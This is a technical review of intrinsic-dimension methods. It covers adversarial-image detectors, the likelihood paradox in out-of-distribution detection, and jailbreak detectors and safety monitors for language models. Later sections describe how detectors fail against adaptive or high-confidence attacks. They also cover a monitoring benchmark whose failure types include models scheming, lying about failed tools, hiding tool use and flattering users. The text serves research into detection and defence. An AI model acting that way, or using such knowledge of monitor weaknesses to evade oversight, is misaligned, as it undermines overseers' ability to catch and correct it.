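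Two other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues agree. For standard networks, the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of a uniformly random pixel value (1/12, or 0.083). The samples also have about equal power at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does, whereas real photographs have far more power at low frequencies. Salvatore and colleagues describe these perceptual manifolds as "effectively white noise" and interpret this as a property of the sets, but it could equally be a property of the starting images.

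A robust network requires a much larger change before it accepts the image. If the changes for a given class resemble each other, they add variance in the same few directions, which lowers the participation ratio. For example, suppose each change is a random mixture of the same ten patterns and is independent of the starting noise. The participation ratio is about 2,950 when the changes have an average squared length of 3, and about 120 when that average is 100. This calculation varies only how far the samples moved and uses no information about the shape of the accepted set.

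The negative correlation between dimension and distance could therefore be a product of the sampling method. The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy could arise in the same way, since a robust network's outputs are by definition hard to change. The gibberish caption result is also consistent with this explanation, because the search begins with the same kind of noise for every caption and so should give similar estimates.

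The fixed confidence threshold adds to the effect. Standard networks often assign a probability of 0.95 or more to the correct class of a test image, but robust networks typically assign only 0.6 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore far above a robust network's usual confidence on real photographs, which lengthens the search. It also places many of the photographs that a robust network classifies correctly outside that network's perceptual manifold. A fairer comparison would set the threshold at each network's typical confidence on correctly classified photographs.

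### Starting from photographs

In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the truck class, starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. Across the networks, distances from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated. Distances from noise therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to distances from real images, at least for trucks.

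However, the appendix compares only the distances and doesn't give the dimension of the samples that started from photographs, which is needed to answer the objection. For a standard network, these samples would differ only slightly from the photographs, so their participation ratio would probably be close to that of photographs, which is about 10 for a single class. The same set of images the network accepts as trucks would then have an estimated dimension of about 3,060 from one kind of starting image and perhaps a few dozen from another.

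None of this shows that the perceptual manifolds of standard networks are small. They may well fill much of image space, in which case samples drawn evenly from them would also look like noise. One test would be to run a long random walk within the set from each accepted image, until the result no longer depends on the starting image. If walks from noise and from photographs gave the same participation ratio, and that ratio still fell as robust accuracy rose, the correlation would be evidence about the sets themselves.

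## Detecting adversarial and unfamiliar images by local dimension

If adversarial examples tend to leave the data manifold, an estimate of local intrinsic dimension might reveal them, which would make an easily fooled classifier less dangerous. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* with a detector that uses the classifier's internal representations. They presented it as a proof of concept, not as a defence.

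### One estimate per layer

Building the detector takes five steps:

1. Take a batch of 100 unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make two altered copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size.
3. Pass all 300 images through the network and record their representations at every layer.
4. At each layer, measure the distances r₁ to rₖ from an image's representation to those of the k nearest unaltered images in the batch, and estimate the local dimension from these distances.
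5. Train a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability, to separate the adversarial images from the unaltered and noisy ones.

The estimate is the Levina–Bickel formula with k in place of k − 1 in the numerator. Ma and colleagues set k to 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 30 for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, counting operations such as pooling, so the logistic regression receives 26 estimates per image. To check a new image, the detector computes the same layer-by-layer estimates using a batch of unaltered training images.

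### Why a displaced point scores high

Ma and colleagues give two reasons to expect adversarial images to have high local dimension. An attack may change every pixel value, so it can move an image in any of the D directions of pixel space, not just the d directions along the manifold. The altered image's neighbours should also come from several manifolds, which together span more directions than any one of them.

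But the neighbours are all unaltered images, so the estimate can't directly measure the region that the adversarial example occupies. A simpler geometric argument also predicts high values. Suppose the unaltered representations evenly fill a flat d-dimensional sheet, and a point lies at height h above it. A neighbour at distance r along the sheet is then at distance R = √(r² + h²) from the point. The number of neighbours within R grows like (R² − h²)^(d/2), and the slope of its logarithm against log R is

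apparent dimension = d · (1 + h²/r²)

This gives d for a point on the sheet and 2d for a point whose height above it equals the radius of the neighbourhood. The height makes the neighbour distances more alike, which raises the estimate. For example, neighbours at distances of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give an estimate of 10.5 with the detector's version of the Levina–Bickel formula. Lifting the point one unit off the sheet changes the distances to 1.28, 1.35, 1.38 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 23.

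The ratio h/r is small in pixel space because an attack changes an image by much less than the distance between two different photographs. The signal should therefore appear only in layers where the network has magnified the change. As expected, adversarial examples in the CIFAR-10 network became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end, and the difference was largest at the final output.

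Random noise also takes an image off the manifold, but the noisy images had almost the same dimension estimates at the output as the unaltered ones. So leaving the manifold in pixel space is not enough to raise the score. The detector seems to respond to changes that the network magnifies, and the network magnifies adversarial changes far more than random ones.

### The original results

Ma and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image higher than a randomly chosen non-adversarial one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table shows the AUC when the detector was trained and tested on the same attack.

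| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| Repeated steps, stopping at misclassification | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| A fixed number of repeated steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Changes to a few selected pixels | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Optimisation for the smallest change | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

In all 15 cases, the detector beat two earlier measures, one based on the density of the representations and the other on the network's uncertainty. It also seemed to generalise to other attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on the one-step attack achieved an AUC of 82% to 93% on the other four.

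Ma and colleagues also tried an attack meant to change the classifier's answer while lowering the estimated dimension. It failed on at least 95.7% of images against a detector that used a single layer, and on all images against the full detector.

### Dependence on confidence and attack type

These results did not hold up. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the detector on adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. Although these examples had not been designed to evade the detector, it passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

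Athalye and colleagues also explained why the earlier attack on the detector had failed. It followed the gradient of the estimated dimension, which is a poor way to lower the estimate because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves. The failure was therefore due to a weak search method and was not evidence that the detector was robust. They questioned whether high local dimension is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

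Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether better training data would fix the problem. They trained and tested each detector on the same attack at the same confidence setting. For an optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the low-confidence examples but only 40% of the most confident ones. For a related attack that measures the size of a change differently, it caught only 43% even at low confidence. Detectors trained on a mixture of confidence settings did worse, catching less than 45% of the examples from each attack.

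The detector also did badly on adversarial examples made for a different network. On MNIST, the highest-confidence examples fooled the target network at least 94% of the time, and the detector caught only about a third of them.

In a simplified calculation, the estimated dimension measures how uncertain the network's classification is, which suggests why confidence matters so much. Suppose a batch contains ten images from each of ten classes, and the network classifies them all with near certainty. At the output layer, an ordinary image then has ten neighbours from its own class at a distance of about 0.01, and the next ten are about 1.41 away. With k = 20, the estimated dimension is only 0.4. A low-confidence adversarial example lies about halfway between two classes. If the distances to its 20 nearest neighbours range evenly from 0.70 to 0.71, the estimate is about 140. A high-confidence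 adversarial example lies close to the images of the wrong class, so its estimate is again 0.4.

In a more recent test, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) compared a new detector, which does not use intrinsic dimension, with three established baselines, including the method of Ma and colleagues. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All three baselines failed on all four data sets, while the new detector remained robust on two.

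### Keeping every distance

The Levina–Bickel formula adds up the logarithms of the distance ratios, which discards information about the individual distances. For example, suppose the three logarithms for a point's four nearest neighbours are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.03, and those for another point are 0.14, 0.13 and 0.11. Both sets sum to 0.38, so the points have the same estimated dimension, although only the first has an unusually close neighbour.

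*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) therefore keeps every logarithm as a separate feature. Its method, multiLID, uses 260 numbers per image with 13 layers and 20 neighbours, compared with 13 for the original detector. The method also replaces the logistic regression with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can learn non-linear patterns.

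MultiLID detected six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with an AUC of 100% in every case. For each attack, it was trained on 1,600 unaltered and 1,600 altered images and tested on 400 others. Under the same conditions, the original detector's AUC was between 56% and 66% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for two attacks that seek the smallest change that fools the classifier.

This success is not evidence that adversarial examples have high local dimension, because multiLID no longer computes a dimension and its random forest can use any regularity in the distances. The conditions were also favourable, since each detector was tested only on the attack it was trained on, at fixed settings. Lorenz and colleagues state that they don't claim to have solved the problem.

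Their tests across attacks show that the original signal depends on the attack. When they trained the original detector on the one-step attack and tested it on the others, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was almost exactly 50% for one network and between 57% and 70% for another. Ma and colleagues had found 82% to 93% with a third network. On ImageNet, some AUCs were close to 0%. A detector trained on one of the smallest-change attacks scored nearly every image from three other attacks below nearly every unaltered image, so the pattern it had learned was reversed in those attacks. A random forest transferred better, especially between similar attacks, but still failed on some pairs.

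*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applies multiLID to detecting images from diffusion models rather than attacks. It uses ten neighbours at each of eight layers, which gives 80 features instead of eight.

### The dimension of gradients

In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (December 2025) proposed a detector based on the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients. For each image, they compute a vector of how the loss would change with each weight in the final layer. They found that these gradients have a lower intrinsic dimension for adversarial images than for unaltered ones. They attribute this to the loss changing sharply around adversarial images, which confines the gradients to fewer directions.

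To check an image, the detector adds the image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from unaltered images and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the image if the estimate falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for unaltered images. With a ResNet-18 classifier, it detected between 92.7% and 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and between 85.4% and 95.3% on MS COCO photographs.

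These rates cover only the adversarial images. Because of how they were set, the thresholds also flag about 20% of unaltered images, which would be far too many for most uses.

A more serious problem is that the procedure takes the image's true label as an input. The gradient for the final layer's weights is the representation multiplied by p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This difference is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong, so the gradient already contains the information the detector is supposed to find. In practice, nobody knows the true label of a new image, and anyone who did could compare it with the network's answer. Razmjoo and colleagues also focus on attacks that do not take the detector into account, so the high rates are weak evidence of how it would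 perform in use.

### The likelihood paradox

An unfamiliar image may come from a source that the training data did not cover, rather than from an attack. A natural way to find such images is to train a generative model on familiar ones, compute the likelihood of each new image (its probability density under the model), and flag those with low values.

Detecting unfamiliar images by their low likelihood under a generative model often fails badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, even though they never generate house numbers. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise assign higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. Models trained on house numbers, however, correctly assign low likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

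Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that a model can assign high density to a region and still almost never generate an image from it. The probability of generating an image from a region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume, and that volume can be tiny if the density extends in only a few directions.

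In their example, the model consists of two separate Gaussian clusters of points in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is shaped like a disc and the unfamiliar one like a rod. The table uses a width of 1 in the long directions and 0.001 in the thin ones, and omits a constant factor shared by both clusters.

| | Disc (familiar) | Rod (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | 1, 1, 0.001 | 1, 0.001, 0.001 |
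| Local dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Share of generated points | 99% | 1% |
| Volume (product of the widths) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Density at the centre (share divided by volume) | 990 | 10,000 |

The density is ten times higher at the centre of the rod, although 99 out of 100 generated points come from the disc. In general, if a familiar region has m more dimensions than an unfamiliar one, its volume is larger by a factor of (long width / thin width)ᵐ. For images, m could be 10 or more. With m = 10 and a width ratio of only 10, a model that generates one unfamiliar image in a million could still assign unfamiliar images a density about 10,000 times higher than familiar ones.

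The same reasoning explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar images had the higher dimension, a region of high density around them would also have a large volume, and the model would often generate such images.

The geometry explains how the paradox is possible, but not why the models assign high density to house numbers in particular. For normalizing flows, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that these models mostly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of images share. The reason is less clear for diffusion models.

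Poor fit to the training data can't fully explain the misleading likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues replaced the real CIFAR-10 photographs with images that the models had generated themselves, so there could be no mismatch between model and data. The likelihoods were then even more misleading, with the diffusion model giving almost every image of a house number a higher likelihood than its own images.

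### A test with two thresholds

The explanation leads directly to a test with two measurements of each image, its likelihood and the local dimension of the model's density around it:

- If the likelihood is low, flag the image.
- If the likelihood is high but the dimension is low, flag the image as well.
- If both are high, accept it.

For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension with a version of the normal-bundle method, which counts the directions perpendicular to the manifold. For normalizing flows, they count the directions in which the flow stretches random noise by more than a threshold. They set the thresholds for both estimators so that the average estimate on training images matches that of local PCA. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, this calibration raised the AUC from about 73% with a fixed threshold to 93.6%.

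The table compares the two-part test with likelihood alone. An AUC below 50% means the likelihood is usually higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| Clothing | Handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) | 39.4% | 59.6% | 33.9% | 56.8% |
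| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 48.5% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | 15.4% | 91.3% | 21.9% | 95.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Clothing | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The largest gains are for simple images such as digits and house numbers, as the explanation predicts. The test performs close to chance when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the training images. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 49.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, and 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

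Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUC in a way that favours their test. The test has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate. They use whichever pair catches the most unfamiliar images, but someone using the test would have to choose the thresholds without seeing those images. The combined AUC also can't be lower than the AUC for likelihood alone, because setting the dimension threshold to zero gives the ordinary likelihood test. Small gains therefore mean little, but the way the AUC is computed can't account for a rise from 6% to 94%.

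Dimension may not be the best measure of complexity for this purpose. An earlier method corrects each image's likelihood using the image's compressed file size. With the same flows, it scored 93.9% for clothing against digits, almost as high as the two-part test's 95.1%, and 83.5% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The two-part test did better on seven of the eight pairs in that comparison. A model built specially to recognise unfamiliar images did much better on CIFAR-10 against faces, at 88.7%, although it generates worse images.

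The dimension estimates may be inaccurate. Kamkari and colleagues note that, for images, the normal-bundle method gives very different values from established estimators, and suggest that their test works anyway because it depends only on how the estimates rank. Replacing the normal-bundle method with LIDL or FLIPD, which use changes in density under added noise, would introduce another error, because Tempczyk and colleagues showed that these methods can greatly overestimate the dimension at improbable points. By their formula, if the data follow a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, a point five standard deviations from the centre in every coordinate has an estimated dimension of 24.7. The two-part test would still flag such a point because its likelihood is very low, but a test for low dimension alone would miss it.

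### Opposite readings of dimension

Ma and colleagues treat a high local dimension as a sign that an image is adversarial, while Kamkari and colleagues treat a low one as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Both can be right because their estimates measure different things. Ma and colleagues compare an image's representation with those of familiar images, and their estimate rises when the representation is far from all of them. Kamkari and colleagues use a generative model's density at the image, so their estimate depends on how many directions that density extends in.

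The disc and the rod show how one point can give both results. Suppose the centre of the rod lies 10 units directly above the centre of the disc, and 100 points from the disc serve as the reference batch. Those points are all about 10 units from the rod's centre, so the dimension estimate from the nearest 20 is several hundred. The density around the rod's centre extends in only one direction, so an estimate from the model is 1.

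Kamkari and colleagues could not have used a neighbour-based estimator, because it needs data close to the image being measured. For an image of a house number, a model that never generates house numbers can't provide that data. In a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs, the image's nearest neighbours would all be CIFAR-10 photographs, so the estimate would depend mainly on how far the image is from them, not on how simple it is.

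## Jailbreak prompts and the dimension of language-model representations

Detectors that used local dimension to find adversarial images became much less accurate when attackers changed their methods. Researchers have since tried similar ideas on jailbreaks. A prompt has a separate representation for each token, so researchers must first decide which representations to measure.

### Within one prompt or across many

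The prompt-level dimension describes a point cloud with one point for each token in a single prompt. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a 1,024-token prompt gives 1,024 points in 4,096 dimensions at each layer. The dataset-level dimension describes a point cloud with one point per prompt, the representation of its last token. Cheng and colleagues tracked the dataset-level dimension across the layers of language models, where its meaning is disputed.

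The dimension measured within a single prompt and the dimension measured across many prompts can move in opposite directions. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raises its prompt-level dimension. When they shuffled thousands of short sequences and compared the representations of the last tokens, the dimension fell, as Cheng and colleagues had also found.

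Their explanation for the difference isn't fully consistent. They argue that last tokens from different prompts have a high dimension because their meanings are only weakly related, but also that shuffling lowers the dimension by weakening those relations further. Jumbled sequences may instead give the model little to represent beyond the tokens themselves, so the last tokens differ in fewer ways.

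### Shuffling and surprisal

Viswanathan and colleagues studied four models with 32 layers each: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, and cut each one to 1,024 tokens. Their main estimator was Gride with the second and fourth neighbours. Two other estimators, ESS and TLE, gave similar results.

The prompt-level dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. To vary the amount of disorder, Viswanathan and colleagues divided a text into 4 to 1,024 equal blocks and shuffled them. Smaller blocks produced a higher peak. Replacing words with random ones had a similar effect. Replacing 10% of the words raised the dimension measurably, and the increase levelled off at around 40–60%.

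Disordered text is also harder to predict. A text's average surprisal measures how improbable a model finds it:

average surprisal = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The average surprisal is 2.3 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 4.6 if it gives every token a probability of 1/100. In all four models, texts with higher surprisal had higher prompt-level dimension, starting in the early layers. For OPT, the rank correlation between surprisal and dimension was 0.69 using TwoNN and 0.73 using Gride at a larger scale.

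Viswanathan and colleagues trace this link to the network's last layer, whose representations determine the logits, one score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The possible probability distributions over K words form a set with K − 1 dimensions. If all of them are equally likely, the expected entropy, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. This is 1.93 for ten words and 2.60 for twenty, so a higher dimension goes with greater uncertainty.

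However, the softmax function does not guarantee that the dimension of the logits and the entropy of the predictions change together. Doubling every logit lowers the entropy but doesn't change the Gride estimate of the dimension. In Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.6, so they are related but far from interchangeable.

### A probe for malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether the prompt-level dimension could reveal malicious prompts before the model answers. They ran each prompt through Llama, estimated the dimension at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on the estimates. They used three public data sets, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

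For comparison, they trained a second probe on the average entropy of next-token predictions at each layer. A method called the tuned lens produces these predictions from the layer's representations. They also tested two existing safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data set | Tokens per prompt | Dimension probe | Entropy probe | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
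|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100–200 | 79% | 97% | – | – |
| Malicious | 400–500 | 91% | 97% | – | – |
| Malicious | 500–1,000 | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 100–200 | 60% | 94% | – | – |
| Jailbreak | 400–500 | 68% | 98% | – | – |
| Jailbreak | 500–1,000 | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 100–200 | 89% | 96% | – | – |
| Attack | 400–500 | 88% | 97% | – | – |
| Attack | 500–1,000 | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

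Both probes beat the safety classifiers, but the comparison favours the probes, which had trained on prompts from the same data sets.

The figures for the Jailbreak data set are odd because the entropy probe is far more accurate than the dimension probe on prompts of up to 500 tokens but far less accurate on longer ones. Viswanathan and colleagues don't comment on this, and in the text they give the entropy probe's accuracy as 90–95%, which doesn't fit the 65% reported for longer prompts. The order also reverses on the other two data sets for prompts of 500–600 tokens, where the dimension probe scores 97% on both and the entropy probe scores 92% and 88%. An accidental swap of the two probes' figures would explain all of these reversals. In that case, the entropy probe was more accurate on every data set at every length.

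The probe's accuracy doesn't show that malicious prompts have an unusually high dimension. Logistic regression can give a positive weight to the estimate at one layer and a negative weight to the estimate at the next, so the probe may rely on how the estimate changes across layers rather than on how high it is.

### CurvaLID

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, combine local dimension with a measure of curvature. Their detector doesn't need access to the language model under attack. It works as follows:

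1. Convert each word of a prompt into a vector with RoBERTa.
2. Train a small convolutional network on benign prompts to identify which of four data sets each one comes from.
3. Pass a new prompt through this network, take the vector at its second-to-last layer, and estimate the local dimension from the distances to the nearest vectors of other prompts.
4. At each of the network's two convolutional layers, compute the average curvature between consecutive words.
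5. Give these three numbers to a second small network trained to separate benign prompts from adversarial ones.

The dimension in step 3 is a local version of the dataset-level measurement, since each point is a whole prompt. If points evenly fill a d-dimensional ball of radius w, their average distance from the centre is m = w · d/(d + 1). Solving for d gives

d = m / (w − m)

where w is the distance to the k-th neighbour and m is the average distance to the nearer ones. For neighbours at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the estimate is 7.6, close to the 7.9 from the Levina–Bickel formula.

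For consecutive word vectors u and v at an angle θ, the curvature is

θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|)

This quantity measures how much neighbouring word vectors differ in direction, with more weight on longer ones. It is not curvature in the usual geometric sense, because doubling the length of every word vector doubles it, whereas doubling the size of a curve halves its curvature.

Yung and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 benign prompts and 1,319 adversarial ones. The adversarial set consisted of role-play prompts, generated attack prompts, requests with a nonsense suffix, and 300 altered maths problems. The maths problems are designed to cause wrong answers, so they aren't jailbreaks. The average local dimension was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. Overall accuracy was 95.8% with dimension alone, about 78% with curvature alone and 99.2% with both.

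| Test | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 100% | 1.6% |
| Six further attack types, tested separately | 97.6–100% | 0–4.8% |
| Harmful prompts in nine other languages | 98.4–100% | 0–2.5% |
| Benign prompts from two new data sets | 100% | 5.9% |
| No attacks in training (local outlier factor) | 84.0% | 4.7% |
| No attacks in training (isolation forest) | 90.2% | 9.0% |

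The six further attack types are weak evidence that CurvaLID recognises unfamiliar attacks, because Yung and colleagues don't say that they kept these prompts out of training, and they describe many of them as variants of the attacks in the main test. In the last two rows, which are more informative, an outlier detector trained only on benign prompts replaces the second network. This version catches fewer attacks than the one in the main test and flags three to six times as many benign prompts.

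In the language test, the harmful prompts were in languages such as Korean and Swahili, but the benign prompts came from the same four English data sets as before. A program that only checked whether a prompt was in English would have scored just as well.

### A detector that does not use dimension

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) detect jailbreaks from a language model's representations. For each layer, they stack the representations of many prompts into a three-way array indexed by prompt, token position and activation. They approximate the array as a sum of 20 simple components, which gives each prompt 20 weights, and train a classifier on those weights. The number 20 is a fixed setting, not an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

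The classifier separated jailbreaks from benign prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers on. One of the models, Mamba, is not a transformer.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the detector to interfere with jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training and skipped any layer where the classifier's jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as stopped, and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Most of the 22 failures were role-play prompts with repeated instructions to keep to a persona.

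These figures can't be compared directly with CurvaLID's, because stopping a jailbreak is a different task from flagging it and the prompts differed. Kadali and Papalexakis left out computer-optimised attacks, such as nonsense suffixes. Their test jailbreaks came from the same collection as their training jailbreaks.

Even so, jailbreaks can be separated from benign prompts in such data without estimating a dimension. The accuracy of CurvaLID or the prompt-level probe is therefore not evidence that dimension is what distinguishes a jailbreak. Testing that would require running detectors with and without dimension estimates on the same prompts and model, then checking whether adding the estimates catches jailbreaks that were otherwise missed.

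### Nonsense strings and fluent requests

It isn't clear that jailbreaks lie off the manifold. For discrete text, "off the manifold" can only mean that a prompt's representations are unusually far from those of ordinary text, and this distance probably varies between jailbreaks.

If surprisal and dimension rise together, nonsense suffixes are the jailbreaks most likely to raise the prompt-level dimension, because they are very improbable text. But a short suffix has little effect on a long prompt's average surprisal. If 20 of 500 tokens have a surprisal of 10 and the rest have a surprisal of 3, the average is only 3.28.

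Persuasive and role-play prompts are fluent, and similar sentences appear in novels, scripts and online forums, so there is little reason to expect them to have high surprisal or a high prompt-level dimension. CurvaLID nevertheless detected every persuasive prompt in its test, so it must respond to something other than garbled text.

Mismatched generalization, the gap between pre-training and safety training that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe in *Jailbroken*, could explain such attacks, since it doesn't require strange text. The paper also describes jailbreaks that set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, and these need not be unusual in form either.

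Mismatched generalization implies that a detector's reference data matter more than its formula. Even a detector that compares prompts with the safety data has a drawback, because every harmless prompt in the same uncommon format as a jailbreak also looks unusual.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) assumes that each layer's representations lie on a low-dimensional manifold. It also places jailbreaks on these manifolds, and describes them as passing between the regions for malicious and benign prompts. Its detector tracks how the ranking of a prompt's nearest benign neighbours changes from layer to layer. It uses several layers because, under attacks adapted to the detector, jailbreaks and benign prompts became practically inseparable at any single layer. CurvaLID's published tests use existing attacks that were not designed to evade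 it, so they don't rule out the same problem.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

Commercial safety monitors are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because they have already been trained on huge collections of known ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They tested the monitors on those seven, with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

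The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two measures of unfamiliarity. Perplexity, which rises with average surprisal, comes from a model trained on the safe conversations. The Mahalanobis distance compares a conversation's representation with those of the safe ones:

M² = z₁²/λ₁ + z₂²/λ₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the deviation from the average along the i-th principal direction, and λᵢ is the variance of the safe data in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the sum if the variance is 1, but 100 if the variance is 0.01. The measure therefore gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data hardly vary, much like a distance from a flat manifold, but it doesn't estimate a dimension.

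The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of failure | Guard model | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
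| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but their average includes the familiar conversations in the first row. The average for the seven unfamiliar failures alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Detection improved most for jailbreaks, so many of these conversations look unusual compared with the safe training data. This fits mismatched generalization, since the comparison is with a narrow training set rather than all the pre-training data. But the measures cover the model's answer as well as the prompt, and the combined monitor still missed 30% of jailbreaks.

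Measures of unfamiliarity also flag harmless text that is unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data lowered it to 7.6% and barely changed the share of failures caught. A developer who notices such mistakes can therefore correct them with a few examples.

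### Length, surprisal, wording and source

Malicious and benign prompts in these data sets differ in ways unrelated to intent, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

Yung and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the words within each prompt. This estimate correlated strongly with prompt length (0.92) but didn't separate attacks from benign prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues allowed lengths from 500 to 1,000 tokens in their main test, so length could have affected their result too. It can't explain the whole result, though, because their probe was still 85–91% accurate on the Malicious data set within narrow bands such as 200–300 and 400–500 tokens. Cutting every prompt to the same length would rule out this effect.

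The prompt-level dimension rises with surprisal, and the entropy probe is usually more accurate than the dimension probe. The dimension probe may therefore be an indirect measure of how predictable the text is. Viswanathan and colleagues call the two signals complementary, but they don't report a probe that uses both. Neither probe uses the order of the tokens. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that the way entropy rises or falls over a prompt separates jailbreaks from benign prompts better than overall averages do.

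*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful prompts directly from a model's representations. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data sets, but simple word-counting classifiers often came close. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts. Rewording these prompts corrected most of the errors. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

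If all the malicious prompts come from one source and all the benign prompts from another, a detector can separate them by recognising the source. Viswanathan and colleagues' Attack data set has this problem because its benign half is Pile documents, not requests to a chatbot. CurvaLID may be even more prone to it because its first network learns to tell data sets apart. A prompt from a new source might fall between the existing clusters and get a high dimension whether or not it is malicious. When Yung and colleagues trained CurvaLID on two benign data sets and tested it on the other two, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. Source therefore affects CurvaLID's accuracy on those data but doesn't account for most of it.

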